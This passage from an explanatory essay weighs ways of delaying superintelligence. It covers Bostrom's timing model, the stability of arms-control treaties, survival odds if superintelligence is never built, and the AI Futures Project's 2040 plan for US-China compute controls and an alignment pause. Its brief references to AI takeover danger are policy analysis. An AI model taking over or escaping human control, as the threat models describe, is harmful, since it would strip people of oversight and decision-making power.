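Bostrom's other mechanism could cause delay even if everyone were consistent. People in power are usually neither very old nor very ill, so it may be in their interest to wait decades for a safer launch. By then, others will have replaced them, and these successors may have the same reason to wait.

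In Bostrom's basic timing model, however, leaving the decision to people with a low risk of dying would usually make the delay longer rather than endless. When the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his rule gives a wait of nine years for the average person. If the decision always belonged to people with a 0.2 per cent chance of dying each year, roughly the rate for a forty-year-old in a rich country, the wait would be about 35 years. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent each year, they would wait about 150 years, whereas the average person would launch immediately. The delay would be endless only if those in power were much more cautious than the people in the model, or if the risk stayed very high.

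Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, because someone would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a world in which one dominant party, or an international body, controls the timing.

Stronger enforcement reduces the danger that a ban will collapse but increases the danger that it will last forever. The record of arms control suggests that collapse is more likely. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. If a deal on AI had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty.

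### Surviving without superintelligence

Even a permanent ban would not necessarily lead to extinction. The outcome depends on whether the background risk falls, and how quickly. The table shows three possibilities, in which the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and every catastrophe is counted as extinction.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
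|---|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| It halves after 100 years, again after another 200, again after another 400, and so on | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| It falls by 2 per cent of its value each year | 96% | 95% | 95% |

In the first two cases, the yearly risks add up without limit, so extinction is eventually certain, though in the second it may take millions of years. In the third case, humanity will probably survive indefinitely.

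Anyone who claims that never building superintelligence must end in extinction therefore has to show that the background risk will stay high or fall too slowly. New technologies might keep creating dangers as fast as people deal with old ones. But richer societies may spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model. Nobody can predict with much confidence which will happen over thousands of years.

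### Comparing ways to delay

Any design for a delay reduces some of these dangers at the cost of increasing others.

| Design | Dangers it mostly avoids | Main dangers it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company uses up its lead | Permanent ban, war over cheating | Rivals catch up before safety improves enough |
| One country imposes a moratorium | War over a treaty | Less careful developers abroad, military projects, overhang |
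| Countries agree on a prohibition | Open development elsewhere | Secret projects, war over cheating, permanent ban |
| The 2040 plan | Permanent ban, open races | Large overhang, war over cheating, years with powerful AI |

Bostrom finds the first design relatively attractive because it requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimated the leading company was only a few months ahead. In one of his scenarios, a 1.3-year pause lowers the transition risk from 50 to about 26 per cent, and a six-month pause would lower it to about 33 per cent. A short lead would therefore provide most of the benefit, but only because he assumes progress is fastest at the start.

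A national moratorium could last longer. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A government could instead allow any launch that met a safety standard, but he doubts it could define the standard precisely enough.

An international ban with effective inspections could stop military projects as well as companies. But a mistaken ban would be harder to escape because development could not continue anywhere, and Bostrom fears that enforcing it could eventually lead to global totalitarian rule. He considers a more limited agreement less dangerous. For example, if the United States and China were level in AI development, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

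The AI Futures Project recommends a longer process but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Under the deal, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and gradually raise the permitted level of AI. The long pause for alignment work would begin in the mid-2030s.

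Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks there would then be much less reason to hurry. If the aligned AI wanted until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence, he would let it take that long.

The plan's proponents prefer this to a complete shutdown because they expect a shutdown to be unstable and hard to sell to governments. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, favours a shutdown. He expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, though he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

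Davidson supports the basic idea of a slowdown but would start by freezing the supply of computing power and letting methods improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it much harder to destroy valuable existing data centres and factories. The drawback is that secret projects can steal methods more easily than chips. The AI Futures Project thinks a version that limits computing power is worth studying and would be easier to enforce than its own proposal.

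Davidson also worries that the 2040 plan would help China catch up in chips and methods. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race, which he thinks would probably end in a global dictatorship. He still expects the plan to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

Alexander estimates that the inspection technology would take a year or two to prepare. The two governments would also have to accept far more intrusion than a hotline for AI incidents requires.
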